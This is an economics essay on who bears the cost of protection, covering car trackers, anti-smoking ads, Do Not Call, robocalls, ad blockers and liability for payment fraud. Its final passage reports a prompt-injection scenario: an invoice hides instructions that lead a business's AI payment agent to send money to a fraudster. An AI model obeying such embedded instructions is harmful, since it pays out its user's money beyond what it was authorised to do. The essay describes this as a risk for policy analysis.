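LoJack, a system for recovering stolen cars, gives an unusually clear measure of how much protection spills over to other people. A small radio transmitter is hidden in the car, and the police switch it on remotely after the owner reports a theft. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so the buyer's car is no less likely to be stolen than any other, but thieves face a greater risk whichever car they take.

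*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that auto theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, while rates of other crimes hardly changed. People who installed it received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more unit was fifteen times its cost.

The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the working paper, reports that police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it. Every three units installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. At $4,000 a theft, each unit saved other people roughly $1,300 a year. Theft rates fell by half in Boston after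 LoJack arrived and by 35 percent in Newark, though these are raw declines and other things may have contributed.

Insurers bear most of the cost when an insured car is stolen, so they have a reason to subsidize LoJack. Some offered discounts to drivers who had it, but these were far too small to bring installation up to the best level. A likely reason is that an insurer with a tenth of the local market gets only about a tenth of the savings from deterrence, and its rivals get the rest. London's fire insurers had dealt with a similar problem by merging their brigades.

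### Where the prediction weakens

These models predict too little defense when people can benefit without contributing. This problem does not arise when protection is a private good. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang distinguished shared protection, such as keeping a network secure, from steps that reduce only a person's own loss, such as backing up files. Silencing a phone, like backing up files, benefits only the person who does it.

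However, private options can weaken support for a shared defense. If 650 of the 1,000 people in the filter example buy adequate tools, the shared filter would save the other 350 only $17,500 and would no longer be worth its $20,000 cost. Grossklags and colleagues found that in a total-effort game, everyone chooses to protect the network only if the expected loss exceeds the unit cost of protection multiplied by the number of players. With an expected loss of $50 and 1,000 players, protection would have to cost less than 5 cents a unit. Backups also help little with attention, because a person cannot restore last week's beliefs from a saved copy.

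Visible protection can push attacks onto other people. In Mexico, LoJack supplied its trackers only to Ford, which installed them in certain models in four states and advertised which models had them. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48 percent. Protected cars had 119 fewer thefts a year, but the same models in states without the program had 22 more, which offset about 18 percent of the reduction. There was no clear sign that thieves switched to other models. Total theft still fell, but the effect on unprotected owners was the reverse of what Ayres and Levitt had found, because thieves knew which cars to avoid.

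Burglar alarms divert some crime too. In *Alarming Behavior*, Coll measured how much burglary they shift to homes without alarms, and judged that their overall effect on society was probably still positive. Fraud could shift in a similar way if only some banks protect their customers well and criminals learn which ones.

People can also spend too much on defense. Grossklags and colleagues studied a game in which the attacker goes only after the least protected player. Each player tries to be slightly better protected than the others, and for almost all parameter values they spend more than would be best for the group. The cheapest arrangement is to leave one target undefended, ideally a decoy, while the rest do the bare minimum. This result assumes that nobody can stop the attacker. In a version where full protection does stop him, everyone protects fully, as long as doing so costs no more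 than insuring against the loss.

A filter can also delete messages that people wanted. Suppose the $20,000 filter deletes one genuine message for one person in twenty, and each message, perhaps a job offer or a customer's order, was worth $700. The losses come to $35,000, more than the filter's $30,000 net benefit. The provider may never hear about these losses, since people rarely find out what a filter has deleted.

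## Unwanted advertising, 1967 to 2026: counter-advertisements and Do Not Call lists

American regulators began in 1967 to defend something closer to attention than the ships and buildings that lighthouses and fire brigades protected. They acted first against cigarette commercials and later against telephone sales calls. Web users have since adopted software that blocks advertisements.

### Free airtime for anti-smoking messages

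In the 1960s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had a policy called the Fairness Doctrine that required stations to cover controversial public issues and give time to opposing views. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, complained that the New York station WCBS-TV ran cigarette commercials without airing the case against smoking, and in June 1967 the FCC agreed.

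The FCC reasoned that cigarette commercials took a side in a public controversy by presenting smoking as "a necessary part of a rich full life", according to the appeals court's opinion on Justia. Stations that sold time to cigarette companies therefore owed the other side significant, though not equal, time. The FCC limited the ruling to cigarettes because official reports and Congress had already recognized that their normal use could endanger the health of millions.

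The FCC's *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967) records that a law firm acting for several broadcasters petitioned against the ruling on June 20, less than three weeks after it came out. The FCC rejected the petition in September, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968.

Health charities such as the American Cancer Society supplied many of the anti-smoking messages, and the stations ran them for free. If a station sold 30 cigarette spots a week for $1,000 each and ran one free message for every three, it gave up $10,000 a week, a third of its cigarette revenue, assuming it could have sold those ten slots at the same price. The arrangement worked like a tax on stations, collected in airtime, and the more cigarette commercials they ran, the more anti-smoking messages viewers saw.

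Americans aged 14 and over cut their cigarette consumption by an average of 1.6 percent a year from 1964 to 1970, according to figures published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The average fall was 2.6 percent in the last three of those years, when the messages were on the air, which implies a fall of less than 1 percent a year in the first four. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the messages, because news about the dangers of smoking was accumulating and states were raising cigarette taxes at the same time. *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (1981) tried to separate these influences and found that the messages did reduce smoking among teenagers, and that teenagers respond much more strongly than adults to the price of cigarettes.

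Congress banned cigarette commercials from radio and television after January 1, 1971. With no commercials to answer, stations no longer had to run anti-smoking messages. The National Cancer Institute (2020) describes these messages as the most effective campaign against smoking at the time, and reports that tobacco companies made up for the ban by spending more elsewhere. They bought billboards and magazine pages, and sponsored sports, which kept their logos on television. Health groups could not afford to compete, and tobacco consumption began to rise again. There was no systematic national campaign against smoking for about 30 years.

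The ban may have suited the cigarette companies. Each had been buying commercials partly to keep up with its rivals, so stopping them all at once saved the companies money and also removed the counter-advertisements.

Broadcasters gave the counter-advertisements free airtime, and charities paid to make them. The stations did so only because the FCC required it, and only for as long as they sold cigarette commercials. Viewers had no comparable protection from advertising for other products, and after 1970 people who saw cigarette billboards got no free counter-advertisements in response.

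### The "truth" campaign

In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by 46 states. As part of the settlement, they funded the new American Legacy Foundation, which launched a national campaign called "truth" in 2000. Its commercials told teenagers how cigarette companies had misled the public. In one, young people piled up body bags outside the offices of Philip Morris.

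Matthew Farrelly, a health economist, led the best-known study of whether the "truth" campaign worked. From 1997 to 2004, the study followed young people who were 12 to 17 at the start, and compared those in television markets where the campaign ran heavily with those in markets where it ran less. The review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* reports the study's estimate that the campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 adolescents and young adults from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004.

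Comparing places was better than comparing years because the tobacco companies had raised their prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed the settlement. Teenagers are sensitive to price, so smoking would probably have fallen even without the commercials. The method still relies on the heavily exposed markets being otherwise similar to the rest.

Other studies are less consistent. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, asked young people which campaigns they remembered. Those who recalled "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who recalled "Think. Don't Smoke", the tobacco industry's campaign, were no less likely to start and became more likely to say they intended to smoke soon. Recall is a weak measure of exposure, though, because teenagers who already dislike smoking may pay more attention to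 anti-smoking advertisements.

*Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* used a different sample, covering 2000 to 2017, and found no sign that people exposed to the advertisements at 18 were less likely to start smoking in the next year or two. The paper suggests that any effect was short-lived. But many people who ever smoke have tried a cigarette by 18, so these results are weak evidence about the campaign's effect on 13-year-olds.

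If the effect does fade, the campaigns need continued funding. Florida began its own "truth" campaign in 1998. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, surveyed about 1,800 young people at a time, six times during the campaign and twice after the state ended it. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or over. Without a comparison state, the study could not rule out other causes.

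The national campaign also had a funding problem. The tobacco companies owed its main payments only until 2003. After that, they had to keep paying only if they held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market, and smaller competitors had already taken more than 0.95 percent. The settlement also barred the foundation from vilifying tobacco companies. Lorillard, which had signed the settlement, took the foundation to court over this clause and finally lost in 2006.

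The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later got steadier funding. Since 2009, a federal law has required tobacco companies to pay annual fees for the agency's tobacco work, including a youth campaign called The Real Cost. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) followed 5,185 young people between 2013 and 2016 and found those who had seen more of the campaign were less likely to start smoking.

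Tobacco companies paid for the "truth" anti-smoking campaign because the states had sued them, and smokers bore much of the cost through higher prices. The states could sue because they had paid to treat sick smokers and could document those costs in court. Few other kinds of persuasion cause costs that are so easy to document. Young people who grew up between 1971 and 2000 had no such national campaign.

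### The Do Not Call registry

Viewers can look away from a television commercial, but people have to answer the phone to find out who is calling. In a poll cited in *Marketing Privacy* (2003), Americans ranked telemarketing as the fourth-worst idea of the 20th century.

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, companies had to keep their own lists of people who had asked them not to call, so a household had to ask each company separately. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a single national Do Not Call registry. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025), people registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days, and the total had reached 258.5 million by September 2025.

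Registering a number is free, and telemarketers pay for access to the list. They must download the registered numbers and remove them from their own lists at least every 31 days. From October 2026, access costs $85 per area code, up to $23,425 for the whole country (Rijo, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*, 2026). The first five area codes are free. Exempt callers, such as some charities and political campaigns, can get the whole list free (TCPAWorld, *FTC Announces 2027 Telemarketer Fees*, 2026). A roofing company that calls homes in ten area codes would therefore pay $425 a year.

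In the 2025 fiscal year, 1,834 organizations paid a total of $17.7 million to use the registry, or about 7 cents for each registered number. Another 7,182 paid nothing because they needed five area codes or fewer. The number of organizations using the registry has dropped from 12,107 in 2021 to 9,725, according to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

The FTC can sue companies that call registered numbers. Since 2003 it has brought 173 cases and collected nearly $400 million, or about $18 million a year. Under the 1991 law, anyone who receives an illegal recorded sales call can also sue for $500, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law deliberately. People who receive live sales calls on a registered number can sue once the same company has called them twice within 12 months.

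One person with a $500 claim might not bother to sue. But if a company makes illegal recorded calls to 10,000 people, their combined claim is at least $5 million, which is enough to interest a lawyer. This is one of the few areas where the law sets a dollar amount for an interruption, and no one has to prove that the call cost them money.

Two court rulings nearly stopped the Do Not Call registry before it started. In September 2003, a week before enforcement was due to begin, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the FTC had no authority to run it. Congress granted that authority within days. A judge in Colorado then ruled that the registry violated freedom of speech because it blocked calls from companies but not from charities.

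An appeals court overturned the Colorado decision in 2004. It reasoned that residents chose whether to register, so the government was not deciding which messages they could hear. The court also accepted that commercial calls had caused most of the problem. The Supreme Court had ruled similarly on junk mail in 1970, allowing a household to make a sender stop. These cases gave people something close to a right to refuse advertising from strangers, at least at home.

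### Did the registry push calls onto other people?

Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png studied this question in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, using the delay between registration and protection. For people who had registered by August 31, 2003, telemarketers had to stop calling on October 1. People who registered later had to wait three months.

Markets with 1 percent more early registrations had 3.1 percent more new registrations after October 1. In a town with 10,000 early registrations and 5,000 later ones, for example, 100 more early registrations would have been associated with about 155 more later ones. The researchers attributed the pattern to the effect of registered people on everyone else, and ruled out individual preference and social influence as explanations.

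According to a summary by HKUST (2017), the university where Hui worked, their explanation is that people who hated sales calls registered first, so those left over were more likely to buy something. Calling them became more profitable, telemarketers called them more, and some of them registered in response. However, the study measured registrations, not calls, and describes the extra calls only as a possible cause.

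If they are right, the registry worked like the Mexican car trackers that moved some thefts to other states. Callers could see exactly who had protection. The harm was smaller than with the cars, since anyone getting more calls could register for free.

Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, argued that the registry might even help marketers by sparing them calls to people who would never buy. That weakens Anderson and de Palma's finding that too many people opt out, which depends on senders losing profit. Hui also suggested that filtering calls might work better than hiding from them, an option he had analyzed in Hann, Hui and colleagues (2008), *Consumer Privacy and Marketing Avoidance*.

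### Why robocalls overtook the registry

Calls from legitimate companies fell sharply after 2003. But the registry only stops callers who consult it, and by the end of the decade it had become very cheap to call people without checking the list. Internet telephony let anyone call from anywhere in the world, software could dial numbers and play a recording, and callers could easily display a false number.

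If a live sales call costs 50 cents in wages, a recorded call costs 1 cent, and each sale brings in $20, the live caller needs one buyer in every 40 calls to break even and the robocaller needs one in 2,000. The robocaller has almost nothing to gain from paying for a list of people who do not want his calls, and he may be in a country where the FTC cannot reach him.

Monthly robocall complaints to the FTC rose from about 63,000 in late 2009 to more than 375,000 in fiscal year 2017, fell to 92,000 in 2024, and rose again to 133,000 in 2025. These complaints are unverified, and some people have probably stopped reporting calls.

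The call-blocking company YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) provides some more recent figures. In July 2026, robocalls averaged 139 million a day, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), and the month's total was the highest in a year. Over 12 months, Americans received 48.7 billion robocalls, about 140 per person, but that was the lowest 12-month total since September 2022. The count includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders, and about half of July's calls were telemarketing or suspected scams. The consumer group PIRG's *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) counted only unwanted calls and reported that they had reached a six-year high.

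### Who pays to authenticate and trace calls

In 2019 Congress told the FCC to make phone companies check that callers have a right to the numbers they use. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how sure it is that the caller has a right to the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can warn the customer or block the call. The signature is lost if the call passes through older equipment that does not use internet technology.

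Phone companies pay for authentication. Under STI-GA's *Policy Decision 005* (2025), the industry body that runs the system charges each provider 0.002705% of its revenue in 2026. A company with $10 billion in revenue pays $270,500, and one with $10 million pays about $270. Most of the expense is upgrading networks. The 2019 law bars phone companies from adding a separate charge for authentication to household bills, but they can still recover the cost by raising their general prices.

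The system depends on nearly everyone taking part, so it is close to a weakest-link problem. By late September 2025, only 44 percent of phone companies had fully installed the required software, down from 47 percent in 2024, according to the PIRG study reported by CBS News. Large carriers have done much better than small ones, which face a "fundamentally different financial calculus", an executive at the network company TNS said in GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*. A large carrier loses business if its customers stop trusting their phones, while a small one that passes along calls from abroad may earn most of its money from the traffic others want to stop.

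To trace a suspicious call, investigators ask the company that delivered it which company passed it on, and repeat the question with each company until they reach the source. The FCC registers one private group to do this, the Industry Traceback Group (FCC, 2026). USTelecom, the phone industry's trade association, leads the group, and no one else applied when the FCC asked for applicants in 2025, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025). Phone companies have to answer the group's requests within 24 hours. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight companies that had repeatedly failed to respond and gave all other providers two days to stop accepting their calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026).

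Callers have adapted to these measures. Scammers now obtain real numbers because faking them has become harder, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office (2026), which puts Americans' losses from scam robocalls and texts at nearly $2 billion in 2025. In May, the FCC (2026) proposed cutting off more of the companies that enable illegal calls and setting specific rules for how phone companies check the providers they take calls from. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted in November to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers. Holding intermediaries responsible is harder in court. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed an FTC case against one internet phone company, ruling that the law protecting websites from liability for their users' content also protected the company.

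Public money has paid for some of the detection. In 2012 the FTC offered a $50,000 prize for a way to block robocalls and received 798 entries. Nomorobo, one of the winners, reports that it has since blocked nearly 4.1 billion calls. The prize was a cheap way to address a best-shot problem, where the result depends on the single best effort. Since 2017 the FTC has also published a daily list of the numbers that people complain about, and several blocking companies say it has improved their filters.

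Telemarketers who obey the law pay for the registry, because they face fines and lawsuits if they ignore it. Phone companies pay for authentication and tracing, partly because the FCC requires it and partly because nuisance calls make their service worth less. Customers of small carriers that have not upgraded are unprotected, as is anyone a scammer calls from a real number. The registry does not stop political calls, surveys, charity appeals, or sales calls from companies the recipient has bought from in the past 18 months.

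### Ad blockers

No agency runs a registry for the web, so people have built their own. When a browser opens a news page, it also fetches advertisements and tracking software from many other companies. An ad blocker compares each request with a filter list, a set of rules describing known advertising, and blocks any that match.

The most widely used list, EasyList, dates from 2005, and a small group of volunteers maintains it. They have to keep rewriting its rules because publishers keep changing their pages to get around them. Users help by reporting advertisements that get through. The list is a public good, so companies that build ad blockers for profit can use it without contributing. The maker of uBlock Origin, a popular free blocker, refuses donations.

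Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, introduced Acceptable Ads in 2011, a program that lets some advertisements through the blocker by default. These ads must be clearly labeled, must not interrupt the text, and may take up no more than 15 percent of the part of the page that first appears on screen. Companies that gain more than 10 million extra ad views a month from the program pay Eyeo, usually 30 percent of the additional revenue. At that rate, a publisher that gains 20 million views worth $2 per thousand pays Eyeo $12,000 of the $40,000 in extra revenue. The Financial Times reported in 2015 that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies paying.

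This gives Eyeo a conflict of interest. It earns nothing from advertisements that stay blocked, so its income depends on attracting users who want to avoid advertising and then letting some advertisements through to them. The German publisher Axel Springer sued, arguing that Eyeo was interfering with Springer's business and charging publishers to undo the damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Eyeo in 2018, reasoning that users themselves decided whether to install the blocker.

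Eyeo says in its defense that about 90 percent of the companies in the program pay nothing, and that nobody can buy an exception for an advertisement that breaks the rules. Users can turn the exceptions off, and since 2017 a separate committee has set the criteria. Eyeo also argues that most of its users accept modest advertising because they know it funds the sites they read. These are reasonable points, and the fees have supported a free product for years. But few people change a default setting, and the criteria mainly concern where an advertisement appears and how it looks. A small, well-labeled advertisement can still be misleading, or target someone because a model predicts they are easy to persuade.

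Ad blockers also depend on the companies that make browsers. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, changed the rules for extensions to its Chrome browser, and by 2025 the full version of uBlock Origin no longer worked in it. Google said the change improved security, privacy and speed. Users can switch to a weaker version or to another browser such as Firefox, but most people browse with Chrome.

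Volunteers give their time to ad blocking because they dislike advertising or enjoy the work, and large advertising companies pay Eyeo because it controls access to people they want to reach. Publishers lose revenue, and may recover some of it by charging readers or showing more advertisements to people without a blocker. Blockers work poorly inside phone apps, where the app's owner controls what the software loads. Even on the web, they don't change how a feed ranks ordinary posts.

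## Payment fraud, 1974 to 2026: banks made liable for losses

Losses from payment fraud can be measured to the cent, unlike the harm from seeing too many advertisements, so lawmakers can decide who must bear them. Congress mostly made banks liable for losses from stolen cards and passwords, and banks responded by building detection systems that their customers could not have built themselves.

### The $50 limit

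In the late 1960s American banks mailed out millions of credit cards that nobody had requested, and thieves stole some of them from mailboxes. In 1970 Congress banned the practice and capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Congress has never raised the cap, although prices have risen about eightfold since. If a customer denies making a purchase, the bank has to prove that she authorized it.

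Congress added rules for settling billing disputes in *Public Law 93-495* (October 1974). A cardholder has 60 days to report a billing error in writing. The card company must then investigate, and it cannot collect the disputed amount until it has finished. A bank cannot take the money from the customer's checking account instead.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects users of debit cards and electronic transfers less than credit card users are protected. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of discovering the loss can lose at most $50, and one who reports it later can lose up to $500. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it can lose everything a thief takes after that.

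Suppose a bank has issued a million credit cards, and each year thieves run up $2,000 on one card in every 500. The total loss is $4 million, or $4 per cardholder, too little for any of them to do much about it. With the $50 limit, the bank bears $3.9 million. Software that stopped half of the fraud would save the bank nearly $2 million a year, so it has good reason to buy it. The limit gives the bank the kind of concentrated stake that Olson described.

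In the early 1990s card companies began using neural networks, a form of machine learning, to score each transaction by its resemblance to past fraud. If a card normally used for groceries in Ohio is used to buy three televisions in Miami, the software gives the purchase a high score, and the bank may block it or call the customer. Here AI optimization serves the person being monitored, because the bank loses money when the software misses fraud.

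### Phantom withdrawals in Britain

British and American banks operated under nearly opposite rules until the 2000s. Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) compared how the two countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. An American court had believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal, even though the bank's experts said she must have made it. American regulators then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks told customers who reported such "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, had made a mistake, or had a thief in the family.

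English banks argued that customers who disputed withdrawals must have been careless, because most of these withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, whereas a computer fault would have produced them all over the country. However, bank employees who stole cards and PINs also tended to use them nearby. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that handed out cards and PINs through its branches might expect about two such thefts every business day. Branch staff sent complainants away, so the banks had no central record of complaints that might have revealed the pattern.

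In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. The estimate was later raised to one in 34,000 under pressure from a lawsuit. Anderson guessed one in 10,000, a rate at which about a quarter of people who used a machine weekly for 50 years would run into a problem.

Anderson and Moore reported in *The Economics of Information Security* that British banks spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* that this had puzzled him until Hal Varian suggested the cause was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. British banks could dismiss complaints, so they had little reason to check whether their spending was working.

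This comparison is observational. Anderson was an expert witness for the customers in the lawsuit, in which 2,000 people sought £2 million from 13 banks (Anderson 2015, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*). Banks also kept most of their fraud figures secret. American banks were not especially diligent, since by late 1990 only about 300 of the 1,000 or more that did their own processing had bought the recommended hardware for protecting PINs. But Norway and the Netherlands also made customers prove the bank was wrong, and they too had careless banks followed by waves of fraud, so the pattern is less likely to have been peculiar to Britain.

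Britain later moved toward the American approach. Since November 2009, rules that began as EU law have required its banks to refund unauthorized payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

### How merchants pay, and the switch to chips

Banks recover much of what they spend on fraud from shops, which pay a fee on every card sale. Most of the fee goes to the bank that issued the card. The Federal Reserve's 2011 cap on large banks' debit card fees allowed 21 cents per sale, plus 0.05 percent of the price to cover fraud losses, plus another cent if the bank met fraud prevention standards. On a $40 purchase, the shop paid up to 24 cents, including 3 cents for fraud. Shops usually charge everyone the same price, so customers who pay in cash help cover the cost of protecting cards.

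Shops can also reduce fraud by installing terminals that read chip cards. A thief can copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip produces a new code for each sale, so a copied code is useless. American banks had little reason to issue chip cards when few shops could read them, and shops had little reason to buy new terminals when banks were covering the losses from counterfeit cards.

Visa, Mastercard and other card networks ended the deadlock with a liability rule that took effect on October 1, 2015. If a bank had issued a chip card but the shop could only swipe it, the shop's side bore the loss from a counterfeit. If the card had no chip, or if both sides had upgraded, the issuing bank still paid. A shop that expected $3,000 a year in counterfeit losses now had a reason to buy a $300 terminal. The networks imposed the rule through their contracts with banks, without any new law.

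Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded to chip readers fell by 87 percent between September 2015 and March 2019. That figure excludes shops that had not upgraded and all online sales, where the buyer types in a card number and the chip offers no protection. Fraudsters moved toward online sales, much as Mexican car thieves moved to states without trackers. Online merchants usually bear the loss when a cardholder disputes a purchase, so many pay for their own fraud detection.

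Banks and merchants paid for the defense against card fraud because laws and contracts left them with the losses, and they passed much of the cost on to shoppers. These rules did not protect customers who sent money to a fraudster themselves.

### When the victim makes the payment

A fraudster phones a retired teacher, poses as her bank and persuades her to move her savings to a "safe account". The fraudster does not need to steal her password because she logs in and approves the transfer herself. The British term for this is authorized push payment fraud. Banks long treated the loss as the customer's because they had followed the customer's instructions.

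Some British banks voluntarily agreed in 2019 to refund blameless victims, but they applied the agreement unevenly. On October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory for consumers, charities and very small businesses. The rule covers bank transfers within the United Kingdom, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and can then recover half the refund from the bank that received the transfer.

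If the teacher loses £10,000, her bank may deduct up to £100 and refund £9,900. The receiving bank then pays her bank half of that refund, £4,950. If she loses £200,000, the banks have to refund only £85,000, and she bears the other £115,000. Banks can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning for no good reason. If she was vulnerable to the scam, they cannot refuse on that ground or deduct the £100.

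The split matters because fraudsters need accounts to receive the money, and they often use those of other people, whom they have paid or tricked. The victim's bank can see that a payment is unusual for her, but only the receiving bank can see that a student's account has taken in nine large transfers from strangers since Monday. Before 2024 receiving banks paid little of the cost of refunds, so they had less reason to look for such accounts.

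The regulator reported that in the first three months, banks returned 86 percent of the money lost in cases that the rule covered, so refunds evidently became more reliable. But losses from authorized fraud were 12 percent higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the trade association UK Finance, although the number of cases fell 8 percent. These figures include payments that the rule does not cover, such as transfers abroad, so they are only a rough guide to the rule's effect.

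### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, sets out who bears the loss when a fraudster uses a fake website or message to get someone's banking credentials. The bank pays if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as alerting the customer to outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one of its own, such as filtering out text messages with known malicious links, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

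The framework does not cover people who approve the payment themselves, so someone who falls for a fake investment gets nothing from it. Since July 2025, however, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person insists the deal is genuine. This is one of the few laws aimed directly at victims who cannot tell that someone is deceiving them, and it works by overriding their judgment.

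Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps against scams. The government said it would start with banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Companies that break the rules face fines of around A$50 million or more. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund. The framework's effect depends largely on the detailed codes for each industry, which Parliament left the government to write.

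EU negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Under the agreement, a bank would have to refund a customer who was tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank. Some online platforms earn money from scam advertisements, and a platform that knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it would have to reimburse the banks that refunded the victims. The main rules would apply after a transition period of well over a year.

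Britain's rule gives victims the surest refund, because nobody has to show that a bank did anything wrong. But only banks and other payment companies fund the refunds, even though many scams begin with an advertisement or a phone call. The EU agreement also makes platforms liable, but only once they know about a scam, so they have limited reason to search for scams that no one has reported. In Singapore and Australia, a company that meets its duties owes nothing, so it has less reason to try new defenses that those duties don't require.

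### Fault and cost in the United States

American law gives people who send their own money to a fraudster no general right to a refund. In July 2026, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee declined to shift these losses onto banks, according to *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026). They did support letting banks take longer to make deposited funds available, which allows more time to spot fraud.

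Some victims and officials have turned to the courts. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer, lost $390,000 in a scam that involved gold coins and a fake bill for antivirus software. PNC says it had no obligation to step in. Place (2026) reports in *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* that a state judge let his lawsuit go forward, without deciding whether PNC owes him anything. New York's attorney general alleges that banks do too little about fraud on Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks. Vigna (2026), in *$1 billion may just become the cost of online banking*, suggests that online fraud may be too big for even the largest banks to fight.

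A harder case falls between theft and an authorized payment, such as when a caller persuades a man to read out his security code and then uses it to empty his account. Federal guidance from 2021 treated such a transfer as unauthorized, which would make the bank refund it under the 1978 law. In *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, written for the Cato Institute about a recent case under that law, Singleton (2026) objects to making the bank cover such a loss when it was not at fault. She thinks consumer protection laws should protect people from bad actors.

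Anderson and Moore hold that liability belongs with whoever can best manage the risk. A bank can compare millions of payments, while a customer may see one scam in his life, with a professional scammer rushing him. The objection to making banks liable has intuitive appeal, since the bank deceived nobody and will probably recover the money from customers who never gave their codes to a stranger, but Calabresi would reply that fault is the wrong test.

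The two rules lead to different results when a new defense becomes available. Suppose a bank could screen a million payments for 2 cents each and stop ten scams of $5,000 each. The screening would cost $20,000 and prevent $50,000 in losses. If the bank pays only when it falls below the usual standard of care, and no other bank screens this way yet, it saves $20,000 by not screening. If it has to refund every victim, it will screen the payments, because that costs less than the refunds.

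That argument depends on the bank being the cheapest cost avoider, which varies with the scam. One fake advertisement may reach 50 victims at 20 banks, each of which sees only two or three odd payments. The platform could stop all of them by removing the advertisement. In *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams*, Singleton (2026) called for banks, phone companies, social media platforms and law enforcement to work together, and warned against scapegoating banks that are not at fault. The fact that platforms are sometimes better placed to prevent scams is a stronger objection to making banks pay for everything than the banks' lack of fault. But it supports sharing the loss with platforms, as the EU negotiators proposed, at least as well as leaving it with the victim.

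### Do refunds make people careless?

Customers who know they will get their money back might take fewer precautions, or invent losses. Anderson reported in a 1993 study that false claims under the refund rule cost the average American bank an estimated $15,000 a year. He called this minor abuse, but he was describing disputed cash withdrawals. A dishonest customer could claim much more by pretending that a large transfer to a friend was a scam.

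More recent evidence from Britain, where refunds became compulsory in October 2024, does not so far suggest that they made people much more careless. If they had, the number of scams should have risen, but the UK Finance count fell. Banks were also adding warnings and checks at the time, which could have hidden a small increase in carelessness. The lack of evidence for a large effect is not very surprising, since being scammed is humiliating and victims must then go through a claims process with no certainty of a refund.

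Moral hazard is better documented on the banks' side, as the phantom withdrawals showed, and liability does not remove it completely. In *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson pointed out that once a payment company discovers a rare type of fraud, it can no longer tell the customer she must be mistaken and has to bear the loss. Companies are therefore tempted to wait for academics or the rest of the industry to find new types.

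Banks that are liable for fraud losses may also become too cautious. Since October 2024, British law has let them hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. A buyer whose house deposit is held for three days is harmed in a way that fraud statistics do not record, like a recipient whose filter deletes a job offer.

### AI agents that pay fraudsters

Fraudsters may no longer need to deceive a person. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website after going into administration in January 2026, and fraudsters set up copies of the site to defraud its customers. By June, ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026), by Arzu Abbasova of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank.

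An AI agent can carry out a task and make the payment itself. Abbasova imagines a very small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends him the money. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved the payment.

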